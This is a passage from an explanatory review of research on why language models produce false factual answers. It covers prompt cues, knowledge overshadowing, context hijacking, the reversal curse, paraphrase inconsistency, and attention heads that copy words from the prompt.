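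The last two steps are a beam search, which avoids testing every subsequence of the prompt, because a 30-token prompt has more than a billion. Sun and colleagues chose to replace tokens with similar ones because having another language model fill the gaps produces too little variety. BERT, for example, kept completing "ap" as "apple".

The researchers tested the method on seven kinds of task from HALoGEN, a collection of prompts with programs that check the answers. The tasks included naming software packages, finding scientific references and writing short biographies. For each task, they took the 100 prompts whose errors recurred most often. Each attribution method selected half of a prompt's tokens, and the researchers measured how often the error came back when these tokens were placed in new text. The new text came from BERT, random tokens or one of two ways of prompting ChatGPT.

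| Method | Errors reproduced, Llama-70B | Errors reproduced, Olmo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence tracing | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| Attention weights | 19.8% | 24.0% |
| Gradient SHAP | 19.2% | 27.5% |
| LIME | 15.9% | 19.1% |
| ReAgent | did not finish | 23.7% (five tasks) |

The errors came back more than 20% of the time in both models, even when only a quarter of the tokens remained and the rest were random. In one test, GPT-4o was given only a link to a scientific preprint and asked to summarise it. It instead described the famous paper that introduced the Adam optimiser. The error was traced to fragments of the link, and GPT-4o still produced "Adam" when those fragments appeared in a prompt about a cat jumping over the moon.

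The comparison favours the new method, though, because it searches for cues that reproduce the error in new contexts, and the score measures that. The other methods were designed to explain a single prediction. The score also doesn't subtract how often the error would appear without the cue. On questions that ask for a count and a list, such as planets whose names contain a certain letter, even the weakest method reached 54% with Llama-70B, probably because "Neptune" appears in almost any list of planets.

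Another complication is that the system prompt, the standing instruction above the user's question, stayed the same throughout. In one example, the user asked whether 10463 is a prime number. It is, but the model answered no and gave the factors 103 and 101, whose product is 10403. It gave the same factors when the number appeared in a sentence about "the prime defendant in the curious trial of numerical anomalies". The system prompt still required a yes or no and a factorisation, so the cue may not have produced this output on its own.

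The check against the training data is more informative. Olmo's pretraining corpus, Dolma, has about 400 million documents. For each traced cue, Sun and colleagues calculated the share of documents containing the cue that also contained the false output, and compared this share with how often the cue reproduced the error in Olmo. The correlation was 0.72, so cues that often occur alongside the false output in the training text tend to be the ones that trigger it. Because this is only a correlation, it is weaker evidence than the Tülu 3 experiment described earlier, in which deleting a phrase from the fine-tuning data removed the habit.

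### Knowledge overshadowing

The invented example assumed that the two names were equally common. When one is more common, the term ln P(*o*) gives it a head start. If one answer is 100 times as common as another, its head start is ln 100, or about 4.6, which the cues for the rarer answer have to overcome. A model that had learned those cues perfectly would overcome it easily, but training corrects rare cues most slowly.

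*Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases where a question sets several conditions and the more familiar ones suppress another, so that the model combines pieces of true statements into a false one. This can happen even if every statement in the training data is true. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model asked for a famous singer in North Korea named Kim Jong Un, who fits "famous" and "North Korea" but is a politician.

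In their training experiments, described earlier, a rare statement shares most of its words with common ones but has its own distinguishing part, *b*, and its own answer. Besides model size, two quantities affect how often a model ignores *b* and gives the common answer:

- relative popularity *P*, the number of common statements divided by the number of rare ones
- relative length *L*, the length of the shared words plus *b*, divided by the length of *b*

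In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing word is "singer" and there are six others, so *L* is 7. The error ratio *R* from the previous section followed the same kind of law for both quantities as for model size:

*R*(*P*) = α ln(*P*/*P*_c)  and  *R*(*L*) = β ln(*L*/*L*_c)

Here α, β, *P*_c and *L*_c are constants fitted to the data. In such a law, a tenfold increase has the same effect from any starting point, so going from 2 common statements per rare one to 20 raises *R* by as much as going from 10 to 100.

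After fitting the law to models trained on random tokens, Zhang and colleagues used it to predict the errors of models fine-tuned on ordinary sentences. These sentences stated made-up facts about places, times, the order of events and so on, so that the models could not already know them. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the true rate, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate was 50%. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to random tokens. Nobody can yet use the law to predict the errors of a commercial model, because nobody can count all the ways real text expresses a fact. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem open.

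Zhang and colleagues' evidence from large models consists of single examples. When asked how likely a dead cat placed in Schrödinger's box is to be alive when the box is opened, GPT-4o correctly answered 0%. A longer version listed the contents of the box, starting with a dead cat and something radioactive, and GPT-4o answered 50%, as in Schrödinger's original thought experiment with a live cat. They attribute the change to length, since "dead" made up a smaller part of the longer prompt. However, the added words also describe the apparatus of the original experiment, so they are further cues for "50%". Padding the prompt with neutral text instead would have shown whether length alone changes the answer.

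### Context hijacking

A cue can also come from text that is irrelevant to the question. *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?* (2024) uses the term "context hijacking" for changes to the surrounding text that make a model recall a different fact. For example, a model might correctly complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", but switch to "Chicago" if the prompt first repeats several times that the tower is not in Chicago. The added sentences are true and rule out Chicago, but each one also mentions it.

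The proposed explanation is that language models work like an associative memory, a system that retrieves a stored item from partial clues. A classical associative memory compares the clues directly with stored patterns, but a language model has to compare them by meaning, since "Lion King" and "Elton John" have no words in common. The paper studies this with an artificial task called latent concept association, in which each token has a position in a hidden space of concepts. The context tokens come from the area around the correct output, and a single-layer transformer has to identify that output from them.

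Each token in the context roughly adds to the scores of the concepts close to it. Suppose that attention weights all tokens equally and that a prompt contains four tokens close to Paris and two close to Chicago. Paris then scores higher, four to two. If the prompt mentions Chicago three more times, Chicago scores higher, five to four. The word "not" has no effect on this count. Real models have many layers and can learn to handle negation, so the one-layer model shows how a fact could be hijacked but not how often this happens in a large model.

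In hijacking by repetition, the model may simply be copying from the prompt. The Lion King example is better evidence for association by meaning, because the name "Elton John" was not in the prompt.

### Confident errors

If one cue is much stronger than the rest, the model gives the wrong answer a high probability and repeats it almost every time. This is a problem for methods that detect false statements by looking for signs of uncertainty. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* tests several such methods on models trained on profiles of invented people, with attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability ρ, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace, and otherwise the attribute was random.

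The researchers then asked the model for the birthplaces of people from the training data and of nonexistent people, created by changing a middle name, and tested whether detectors could tell the two kinds of answer apart. Some detectors measured the probability the model assigned to its own answer or how spread out its probabilities were, and another was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations. Some of the detectors worked well when surnames carried no information, but most failed at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B, a model already trained on ordinary text, on the profiles.

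The model's confidence was justified in one sense, because at ρ = 0.9 guessing from the surname would be right for at least nine in ten new people from the same source. The model's probability reflects how well the training data predict the answer, not whether the fact appeared in that data, so a detector that relies on confidence does not separate well-supported guesses from known facts.

The paper also proves this for a simple case. Every example is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In some regions 99% of the labels agree, and elsewhere the labels are random. In a mostly positive region, the average label is 0.99 − 0.01, or 0.98. With enough data, a method that generalises well will predict about 0.98 for both training points and new points in that region, so no confidence threshold below 0.98 can tell them apart. A method that only memorised its examples would be easy to check,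 but it could not predict the labels of new ones. The proof covers kernel regression, which very wide neural networks resemble under certain conditions, so it applies to language models only by analogy.

Training models to admit ignorance helped less as the correlation (ρ) grew. The researchers added training examples in which the right answer to a question about an unknown person was "I don't know". With a higher ρ, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. This was true at every model size from 100 million to a billion parameters.

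The researchers could not set ρ for existing models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, so they estimated it from Wikipedia. For the names and terms in a question and in the model's answer, they divided the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, models reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often when this overlap was large. In two smaller open models, the detectors did little better than chance on the questions with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment, because terms that often occur together may also differ in other ways, such as how well known they are.

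### Association or missing knowledge?

People often take such errors as proof that the model has learned the right answer but an association overrides it. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* interprets one of its examples this way. When asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, the model named the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) instead of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The researchers think it very likely that the model had seen the correct fact in training, since it is on Wikipedia, and that the link between computer scientists and the ACM overrode it.

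Their figures support only part of this. The overlap between "computer scientist" and the ACM was 0.0785, about eight times the overlap with the correct society. But Adve's name also overlapped more with the ACM (0.0006 against 0.0002), so by this measure both the general and the specific cue favoured the wrong answer. A fact can also appear in the training data without the model learning it well enough to recall it.

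In the experiment with invented people, by contrast, a strong association produced false answers almost only when the models hadn't learned the fact. The models had no birthplace to recall for the nonexistent people, so they guessed from the surname. They gave almost no false answers about known people, even at high ρ. Accuracy on those questions fell because the models said "I don't know" too often. However, every known person appeared in 50 differently worded training texts, and most real facts aren't covered that thoroughly.

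A clean test would ask for the fact in a plain prompt and then add the misleading cue. If the model is right only without the cue, it has the knowledge and the cue overrides it. The Schrödinger's cat example comes close to this test, since GPT-4o got the short version right. So does "Madrid is located in", where weakening one matrix in Pythia-1B was enough to make it answer "Spain". The mistaken summary of a preprint fails the test because GPT-4o probably never learned which paper that link points to.

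So the claim is right about only some of these errors. It also treats knowledge as something a model either has or lacks, but the link between a question and its answer can have any strength. A model that has seen a fact a few times may recall it in a plain prompt but not when a familiar cue favors a different answer, and in that case both explanations are partly true.

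## Why an association can be missing when the wording changes

Sometimes no cue in the prompt is strongly linked to the right answer. In the additive model from the previous section, suppose the right answer is a little-known name and a rival name is 100 times as common overall, which gives the rival a head start of about 4.6. A wording whose cues add 6 to the right name favors it by about 4 to 1, while a wording whose cues add only 1 favors the rival by about 37 to 1. Somewhere in between, the two names are equally likely, and the random draw that picks each token decides the answer. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so a wrong answer to one wording doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact.

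### The reversal curse

The starkest failures come from swapping the two halves of a fact. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on invented facts about celebrities. In one group, the name always came first ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). In another, the description did ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne"). Each group had 30 facts, and each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. The training data also included 30 other facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. The largest GPT-3 then answered new prompts as follows:

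| Order in training | Prompt in the same order | Prompt in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly due to strict marking, since the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly.

For the name-first facts, the researchers also compared the probability of the correct name, given its description, with that of a random name from the training data. The two probabilities did not differ significantly in twelve training runs across four model sizes, so training had created no measurable link from the description to the name. However, a model such as GPT-4 easily reverses a fact when the sentence stating it is in the prompt.

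The training objective suggests why. For a sentence in which A comes before B, next-token training lowers

−ln P(A) − ln P(B | A)

The second term strengthens the link from A to B, and neither term contains P(A | B). If all of a model's probabilities were consistent with Bayes' rule, raising P(B | A) would also raise P(A | B), but training does not enforce this. Berglund and colleagues sketch a possible explanation in which an update adds information about B to the model's representation of A without changing its representation of B.

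The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent–child pairs. When given the parent's name, it named the child for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, so this evidence is less direct than the fine-tuning experiment.

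The gap is smaller in newer models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Of the facts GPT-5 could supply when given the original passage, it recalled 82.9% when the question followed the passage's order and 74% when the question reversed that order. Letting GPT-5 reason before answering cut the gap from 9 points to 2. This test is easier than the one with invented celebrities, because a Wikipedia fact may well appear in the opposite order on other web pages.

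### Attempts to remove it

"Daphne is a director" doesn't imply that every director is Daphne, so a model that learned to swap the halves of every sentence would pick up new spurious associations. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines success by whether a model can answer with the correct inverse of a relation, such as "is the child of" for "is the parent of".

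Most remedies train the missing direction in some form. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on one reversal task, while Llama got 0%.

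Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined why such objectives help. They hid words in each passage and trained models to restore them. On the celebrity facts, BERT then answered 86.4% of reversed prompts correctly, and Google's Gemma-3 4B answered 45.0%. Ordinary next-token training left accuracy near zero. When the researchers never hid the entity that the reversed prompt would ask for, both models fell to 0%. The models' representations of a fact and its reverse were quite different, as if stored separately. Using a linear classifier, the researchers found no consistent step from one to the other, although this method could miss a more complicated link.

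A simpler remedy changes only the fine-tuning data. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to raise a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversal tasks from near zero to 50%. This partial improvement shows that the reversal curse is not an absolute limit of next-token models.

### Biographies in one wording and in many

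A model can fail to recall a fact even when the question presents the parts of that fact in the same order as the training text. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. A program wrote one biography per person, with one sentence for each detail, always in that order. For example, the biography of Anya Briar Forger begins with her birth on October 2, 1996 and ends with her job at Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

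The researchers trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on these biographies until it predicted the first token of each detail with over 99% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies it had trained on hundreds of times.

| Biographies per person in pretraining | Correct answers about held-out people |
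|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, same order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Using a model more than five times as large didn't solve the problem for people with a single biography, and neither did training for 1,350 passes over the data. For these people, the model did best on birth dates, which came right after the name, but scored only 33%.

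Allen-Zhu and Li tested where in a biography a model links a fact to a person. They froze nearly all of the pretrained model and trained a simple classifier on its internal state at successive points in the text. With one biography per person, the classifier identified only about 2% of employers until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, its accuracy was already near 100% right after the person's name, before the text had mentioned any of the six details.

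The model trained on one biography per person had therefore tied the employer to the sentences before it. It had, in effect, learned that somebody born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied communications at MIT works at Meta. The question contains only the name, so most of that cue is missing. In a further test, the classifier received only the name, and its accuracy closely tracked how well each fine-tuned model answered questions.

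### Why the two faults come together

In the fixed biographies, the name and the earlier details each identify the employer perfectly, so the training data don't determine which the model should use. Once the model can predict the employer from the earlier sentences, almost no error is left to train a link from the name alone. In the same way, the network that had memorised its exceptions stopped learning to recognise camels. When the sentences are shuffled, about one biography in six starts with the employer, and the model has only the name to predict it from.

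A single wording makes one cue very strong and leaves the others weak. Both effects appeared in another version of the biographies, in which Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording but always put the university before the field of study. They also fixed the order within two other pairs of details. The model predicted the field of study much better after the university had appeared than before, even though the program had chosen the two independently.

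Not every fact needs rewording, though. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies hadn't changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect. So varied descriptions of some people can teach a model to attach details to names in general. The 9.7% is best read as a worst case, because real training text describes many people in many ways.

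Training a model on many paraphrases of a fact in one direction does not teach it to recall the fact in the other. Berglund and colleagues used 30 paraphrases per fact and still got almost no reversals. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) found that models could not go from a person's details back to the name even after the most favourable pretraining, and that GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed such questions in May 2024. Training a model to fill in hidden words does not always solve the problem either. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model on the biographies, it tended to predict a city such as "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" instead of from the person's name.

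### How consistent recent models are

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises results from 2024, including accuracy differences of up to 76 points between prompt formats with the same meaning. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best and worst prompts were 45 points apart.

Rewording a question now changes average accuracy much less, but it still changes individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four benchmarks and discarded any paraphrase that failed either of two automatic checks that it kept the original meaning. Human annotators judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks 92–98% of the time. Thirteen models then answered every wording, without random sampling.

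On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the questions right in their original wording and 37.4% on average across all wordings. Its grade (correct, incorrect or not attempted) depended on the wording for 29.7% of the questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. GPT-4.1 was more consistent on school maths problems, where 15% of the sets of paraphrases got conflicting results. In the Qwen 3 family, larger size and reasoning both improved consistency.

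Some of this instability has little to do with knowledge. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model got only about 1% of SimpleQA questions right, but its grade changed on 47% of them, so almost all of the changes must have been between answering wrongly and not answering.

In a harsher test, Yu, Wu and colleagues (*Hallucination-R1*, 2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make other models fail. They used only questions that the tested model had answered correctly in the original wording. On SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, a single paraphrase made GPT-5 fail 9.9% of the time, and at least one of five paraphrases made it fail on 26.0% of the questions. If the failures were independent, the second figure would be about 41%, so they cluster on certain questions, as one would expect if some facts have weaker links than others. The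 much smaller Qwen2.5-3B failed at least once on 86.7% of its questions.

These rates apply to wordings chosen to cause errors, not to the way people normally ask. Another language model judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, and the scores may include errors GPT-5 would also make if it answered the original question again.

Rewording an ordinary question can leave the meaning of the answer largely unchanged. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu from online discussions, running each prompt 30 times. The answers stayed close in meaning across the repeated runs and across five reformulations of each question. For 13 of the 15 questions, GPT-5's score across reformulations was higher than its score for repeating the same prompt. But this is a small sample from one topic, and consistent answers can still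 be wrong.

### Stored, or never learned?

If a model gets one wording right and another wrong, it may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it the second time, or it may have guessed correctly the first time. Faghih and colleagues treat success on at least one wording as a sign of hidden knowledge, but each extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess. When they had seven models paraphrase each question before answering it, six got more SimpleQA questions right. For GPT-3.5, the main change was that it declined to answer less often. Its correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

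The biography experiments distinguish between the two explanations much better, because the researchers controlled all of the model's training data. A model that predicts a person's employer almost perfectly in the original text has stored it in some form. If the model can't answer a question about that employer, even after learning from thousands of similar questions, it is failing to retrieve what it stored.

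Calderon and colleagues adapted this idea to commercial models, whose training data are secret. They counted a fact as stored if the model, given the Wikipedia text that precedes it, could either complete the sentence with the fact or answer a question about it. They counted a fact as known if the model answered all four questions about it correctly without that text, two in each direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without reasoning first.

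The unequal standards account for part of this gap. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task would pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time, but all of four tasks only 66%. The surrounding text may also let a model work out an answer it hasn't stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

Comparisons that use the same standards throughout are more convincing. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most popular pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular, a difference of 5 points. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most popular pages and 63.3% of those from the least popular, a difference of about 21 points. In models trained to reason, reasoning also recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference suggests that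 not all of the original failures were gaps in knowledge.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical comparisons. This doesn't contradict the paraphrase studies, because their test compared the overall distribution of scores for two styles of question, which can stay the same when some questions' scores rise and others fall.

For the reversal curse, the view that the model never learned the answer is partly right. GPT-3 had learned the facts about the invented celebrities, since it could state them in the trained order, but it showed no sign of a link in the other direction. Calderon and colleagues argue that current models have links in both directions, because they recognise the answer to a reversed question in a multiple-choice test as easily as the answer to a direct one. But the options in a multiple-choice test include the missing cue. If a model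 is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and sees "Oasis" among the options, it can use the link from Oasis to the club without having one from the club to Oasis.

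## How words already in the prompt become more likely

Listing "Oasis" among the options also puts the word in the prompt, which alone makes a model more likely to write it. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that language models give a higher probability to tokens that already appeared in the prompt, even tokens picked at random. They call this contextual entrainment. Entrainment doesn't require a learned link between two words, as the association between yellow and school buses does, because the cue and the output are the same word. It may arise because texts often repeat words, so giving earlier words a higher probability improves a model's predictions.

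### The basic experiment

Niu and colleagues used LRE, a dataset that groups facts by relation, such as countries and their capitals or fruits and their colours. They put a short context in front of a question such as "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" and measured how the probabilities of the next token changed. They used four types of context:

- related, a true statement about something else ("On the inside, bananas are white.")
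- irrelevant, a true statement from another relation ("The capital of Canada is Ottawa.")
- random, a single token with no connection to the question ("Promotion")
- counterfactual, a false version of the related statement ("On the inside, bananas are green.")

Each context contains a distractor, a wrong answer such as "white", "Ottawa", "Promotion" or "green". The researchers tested GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and four Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B gave these average probabilities:

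| Context | Distractor, without and with context | Right answer, without and with context |
|---|---|---|
| Related | 0.48% → 3% | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 0.008% → 0.25% | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 0.034% → 0.35% | 38% → 34% |

In all five models, irrelevant and random contexts made the distractor roughly 10 to 100 times as likely on average. Related contexts made it only about 4 to 7 times as likely, but "white" is a plausible colour for a fruit and starts from a much higher probability than "Promotion". In Llama-3.1-8B, the distractor's logit rose by 4 to 5 with all three kinds of context. A rise of 4 multiplies a token's odds by about 55 against any token whose logit stays the same.

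False statements had a stronger effect than true ones. If only a word's presence in the prompt mattered, "green" and "white" should become more likely by about the same amount, so meaning must affect the size of the effect. Niu and colleagues take this as a warning about misinformation in prompts but do not explain why false statements have more influence.

### Why the right answer usually survives

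A token with a probability of 0.01% that becomes 100 times as likely has a probability of only 1%. The right answer, at around 35%, is still far more likely. A program that samples tokens according to their probabilities would write the distractor in about one in a hundred answers.

The risk is greater when the distractor was already plausible. When a statement about one landmark came before a question about which continent another landmark is on, Llama-3.1-8B's probability for the wrong continent rose from 0.9% to 7%, while its probability for the right one fell from 36% to 28%. Adding the single word "Asia" before the prompt "Greece is located on the continent of" was enough to distract the model.

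A related context can also help by showing what kind of answer is expected. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When the prompt began with a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia, the model's top answers included "Spanish".

### Induction heads

Attention heads called induction heads also copy from the prompt, but only after a repeated prefix. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. For example, a model that has seen the meaningless sequence "Category 40 ids node struction" will predict "struction" when "Category 40 ids node" appears again. The small transformer in the noisy recall task learned to copy this way.

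A random token at the start of the prompt, such as "Promotion", has nothing before it that could recur, so induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, cannot explain why it becomes more likely. The other contexts do not rule out induction as clearly. In the mango example, "are" comes just before "white" and again just before the answer, so induction heads may help make "white" more likely.

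### Finding the heads responsible

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, far too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead gave each head a switch that either keeps its output or sets it to zero, and used gradient descent to learn which heads to switch off. An on-off switch cannot change gradually, as gradient descent requires, so each switch has an adjustable number that determines how likely it is to be off. At each step, the program draws the switch positions at random, runs the model, and then updates these numbers as if the switches could take values in between. The model's own weights stay fixed. The training minimises

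*z*(distractor) − *z*(answer) + λ × (expected share of heads switched off)

where *z* is a token's logit and λ sets the penalty for switching heads off. Without this penalty, the search could switch off many heads that make little difference.

For 15 relations, the researchers found between 30 and 110 of these "entrainment heads", or about 3 to 10% of the total. The set for capital cities had 36. Ablating it had the following effect on facts that the search had not used:

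| Capital cities | No context | With context | No context, heads off | With context, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distractor | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Lead of the answer | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Average rank of the distractor | 1,757 | 38 | 1,707 | 1,290 |

With the heads turned off, the context barely raised the distractor's logit. The right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all four conditions, so entrainment reduced its lead but did not change the model's most likely output.

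Niu and colleagues report that removing the heads does little other harm. They tested in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt, using spelling correction, translation and arithmetic. They counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top three tokens, and accuracy fell by at most 3 points.

The effect looks less benign if the right answer has to rank first. Accuracy at naming a landmark's country then fell from 72% to 54.5%, although accuracy at naming a country's language rose from 37% to 60.3%. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unreliable because some questions have several good answers, such as red and green for the colour of apples. This objection applies less to landmarks, most of which are in only one country.

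### One set of heads or many?

Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation because their search found different heads for each one. This is weak evidence, since the search also found different heads when they repeated it for the same relation. Across five searches for capital cities, any two sets had only 32–55% of their combined heads in common, though this is far more than the 3–5% expected by chance.

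Removing the capital-city heads also reduced entrainment in other relations. For a country's largest city, it increased the answer's lead from 8.68 to 13.27, almost as much as removing that relation's own heads (13.35). For products and the companies that make them, it increased the lead from 3.62 to only 7.42, compared with 16.47 when that relation's own heads were removed.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, searched for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B using prompts such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". The prompts covered 19 types of relation in four families, such as parts and wholes. The researchers ran the search on one relation at a time, on one family at a time, and on a mixture of all the relations, keeping the 80 highest-ranked heads each time.

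They measured success by normalised recovery, the share of the answer's lost lead that an ablation restores:

*R* = [*M*(context, heads off) − *M*(context)] / [*M*(no context) − *M*(context)]

Here *M* is the answer's logit minus the distractor's. A score of 0 means the ablation made no difference, and 1 means it fully reversed the drop in *M* caused by the context. They counted only prompts where the model preferred the right answer without the context and where adding the context reduced that answer's lead by at least 0.5.

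Values above 1 mean that the answer's lead was larger after the ablation than it had been without any context. In the capital-city averages from Niu and colleagues, the context reduced the lead by 3.07 and the ablation increased it by 5.51, so *R* is about 1.8. Switching off the heads increased the lead even without a context. The statement about another capital also raised the logit of the right answer, and this benefit remained after the ablation. A higher *R* is therefore not always better, and an *R* of 1.4 does not mean that an ablation removed 140% of the copying.

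| Heads ablated (80 in each case) | Normalised recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations | 1.464 |
| Found on the tested relation | 1.404 |
| Found on the tested relation's family | 1.306 |
| Rarely found by the relation-specific searches | 0.082 |
| Random | −0.091 |

The difference between 1.464 and 1.404 matters little, and the relation-specific sets did slightly better in two of the four families. But a single set worked about as well as 19 separate ones, which counts against Niu and colleagues' view. The single set shared an average of 33 of its 80 heads with each relation-specific set, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi found a similar overlap in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

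The relation used to find the heads still makes some difference. Heads found on the tested relation increased the answer's lead by 4.72, heads from another relation in the same family by 3.16, and heads from a different family by 2.80. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a shared core plus some heads that matter more for particular relations. This fits the evidence better than the view that all the heads are shared or that all are specific to one relation. However, their prompts repeat the same sentence pattern, so some of the shared heads may be induction heads copying "Tokyo" after the second "is".

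They also tried a milder intervention, replacing the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with those from the same prompt without the context, rather than setting them to zero. In a test of 100 prompts, this restored 60.4% of the lost lead, compared with 6.5% for the rarely found heads. So the shared heads carry much of the context's influence, but zeroing them does more than remove that influence.

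The mixed set's main advantage is that removing it does less harm to the model's general accuracy. On LRE questions without any context, the intact model had the right answer among its top three tokens 82.9% of the time. This rose to 84.1% without the mixed set's heads, but fell to an average of 78.5% without a relation-specific set. Removing the 80 heads found on capital cities lowered it to 72.2%, and accuracy at naming a star's constellation fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. Niu and colleagues removed only 36 heads for capital cities, which may be why they saw less damage.

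Removing the mixed set did not affect simple spelling and translation tasks. On 272 harder prompts, where the model had to infer an artificial rule from examples, the right answer ranked first just as often (31.6%) but was in the top ten less often (61.0%, down from 66.9%). The largest loss was on tasks with invented labels, which makes sense because only their appearance in the prompt makes those labels likely.

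### From words to sentences

A model can also become more likely to repeat a whole sentence from its prompt. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) put a statement such as "Paris is part of France." before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" and measured how much this raised the statement's average log-probability per token as an answer.

The average rise was 2.02 across Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each tested with and without instruction tuning (fine-tuning to follow instructions). A rise of that size makes each token about 7.5 times as likely, and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as likely. A six-token sentence that started at one in a billion would still have a probability of only about 0.02%.

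Liu and Chu treat this as the sum of the individual tokens' entrainment. But once the model has written "Paris", it has started a sequence that is already in the prompt, and induction heads can complete it. Much of the rise may therefore come from ordinary pattern completion.

They also let the models answer freely and counted an answer as correct if it contained the right word. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

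| Context | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 80.3% |
| True statement about another subject | 35.6% | 76.2% |
| False statement about the same subject | 29.9% | 63.0% |

A true but irrelevant statement lowered the instruction-tuned models' scores by only about 4 points but the base models' by 32. Some of the base models' errors may not be copying, since a base model may continue the text with something other than an answer. The false statements, such as "Tokyo is part of France", answer the question incorrectly, whereas those in Niu and colleagues' experiment were about another subject. A model that repeats these incorrect answers may therefore be relying on the information in the prompt rather than merely repeating a word.

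Liu and Chu also found heads that work across relations. They ran a separate search for each of 16 relations and kept the heads that were switched off in at least half of the searches, about 2–4% of all heads. Ablating these shared heads lowered the average rise from 2.02 to 1.11, while ablating the heads found for each relation lowered it to 0.05. On questions without a context, ablating the shared heads reduced accuracy by 2.3 points, and ablating the relation-specific heads reduced it by 6.8.

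Accuracy was about 17 points lower with a true statement in front of the question than without one. Ablating the shared heads nearly halved the model's tendency to repeat the statement but recovered only about 4 of those points. Either the remaining entrainment is enough to cause most of the errors, or the context also lowers accuracy in other ways.

### Model size

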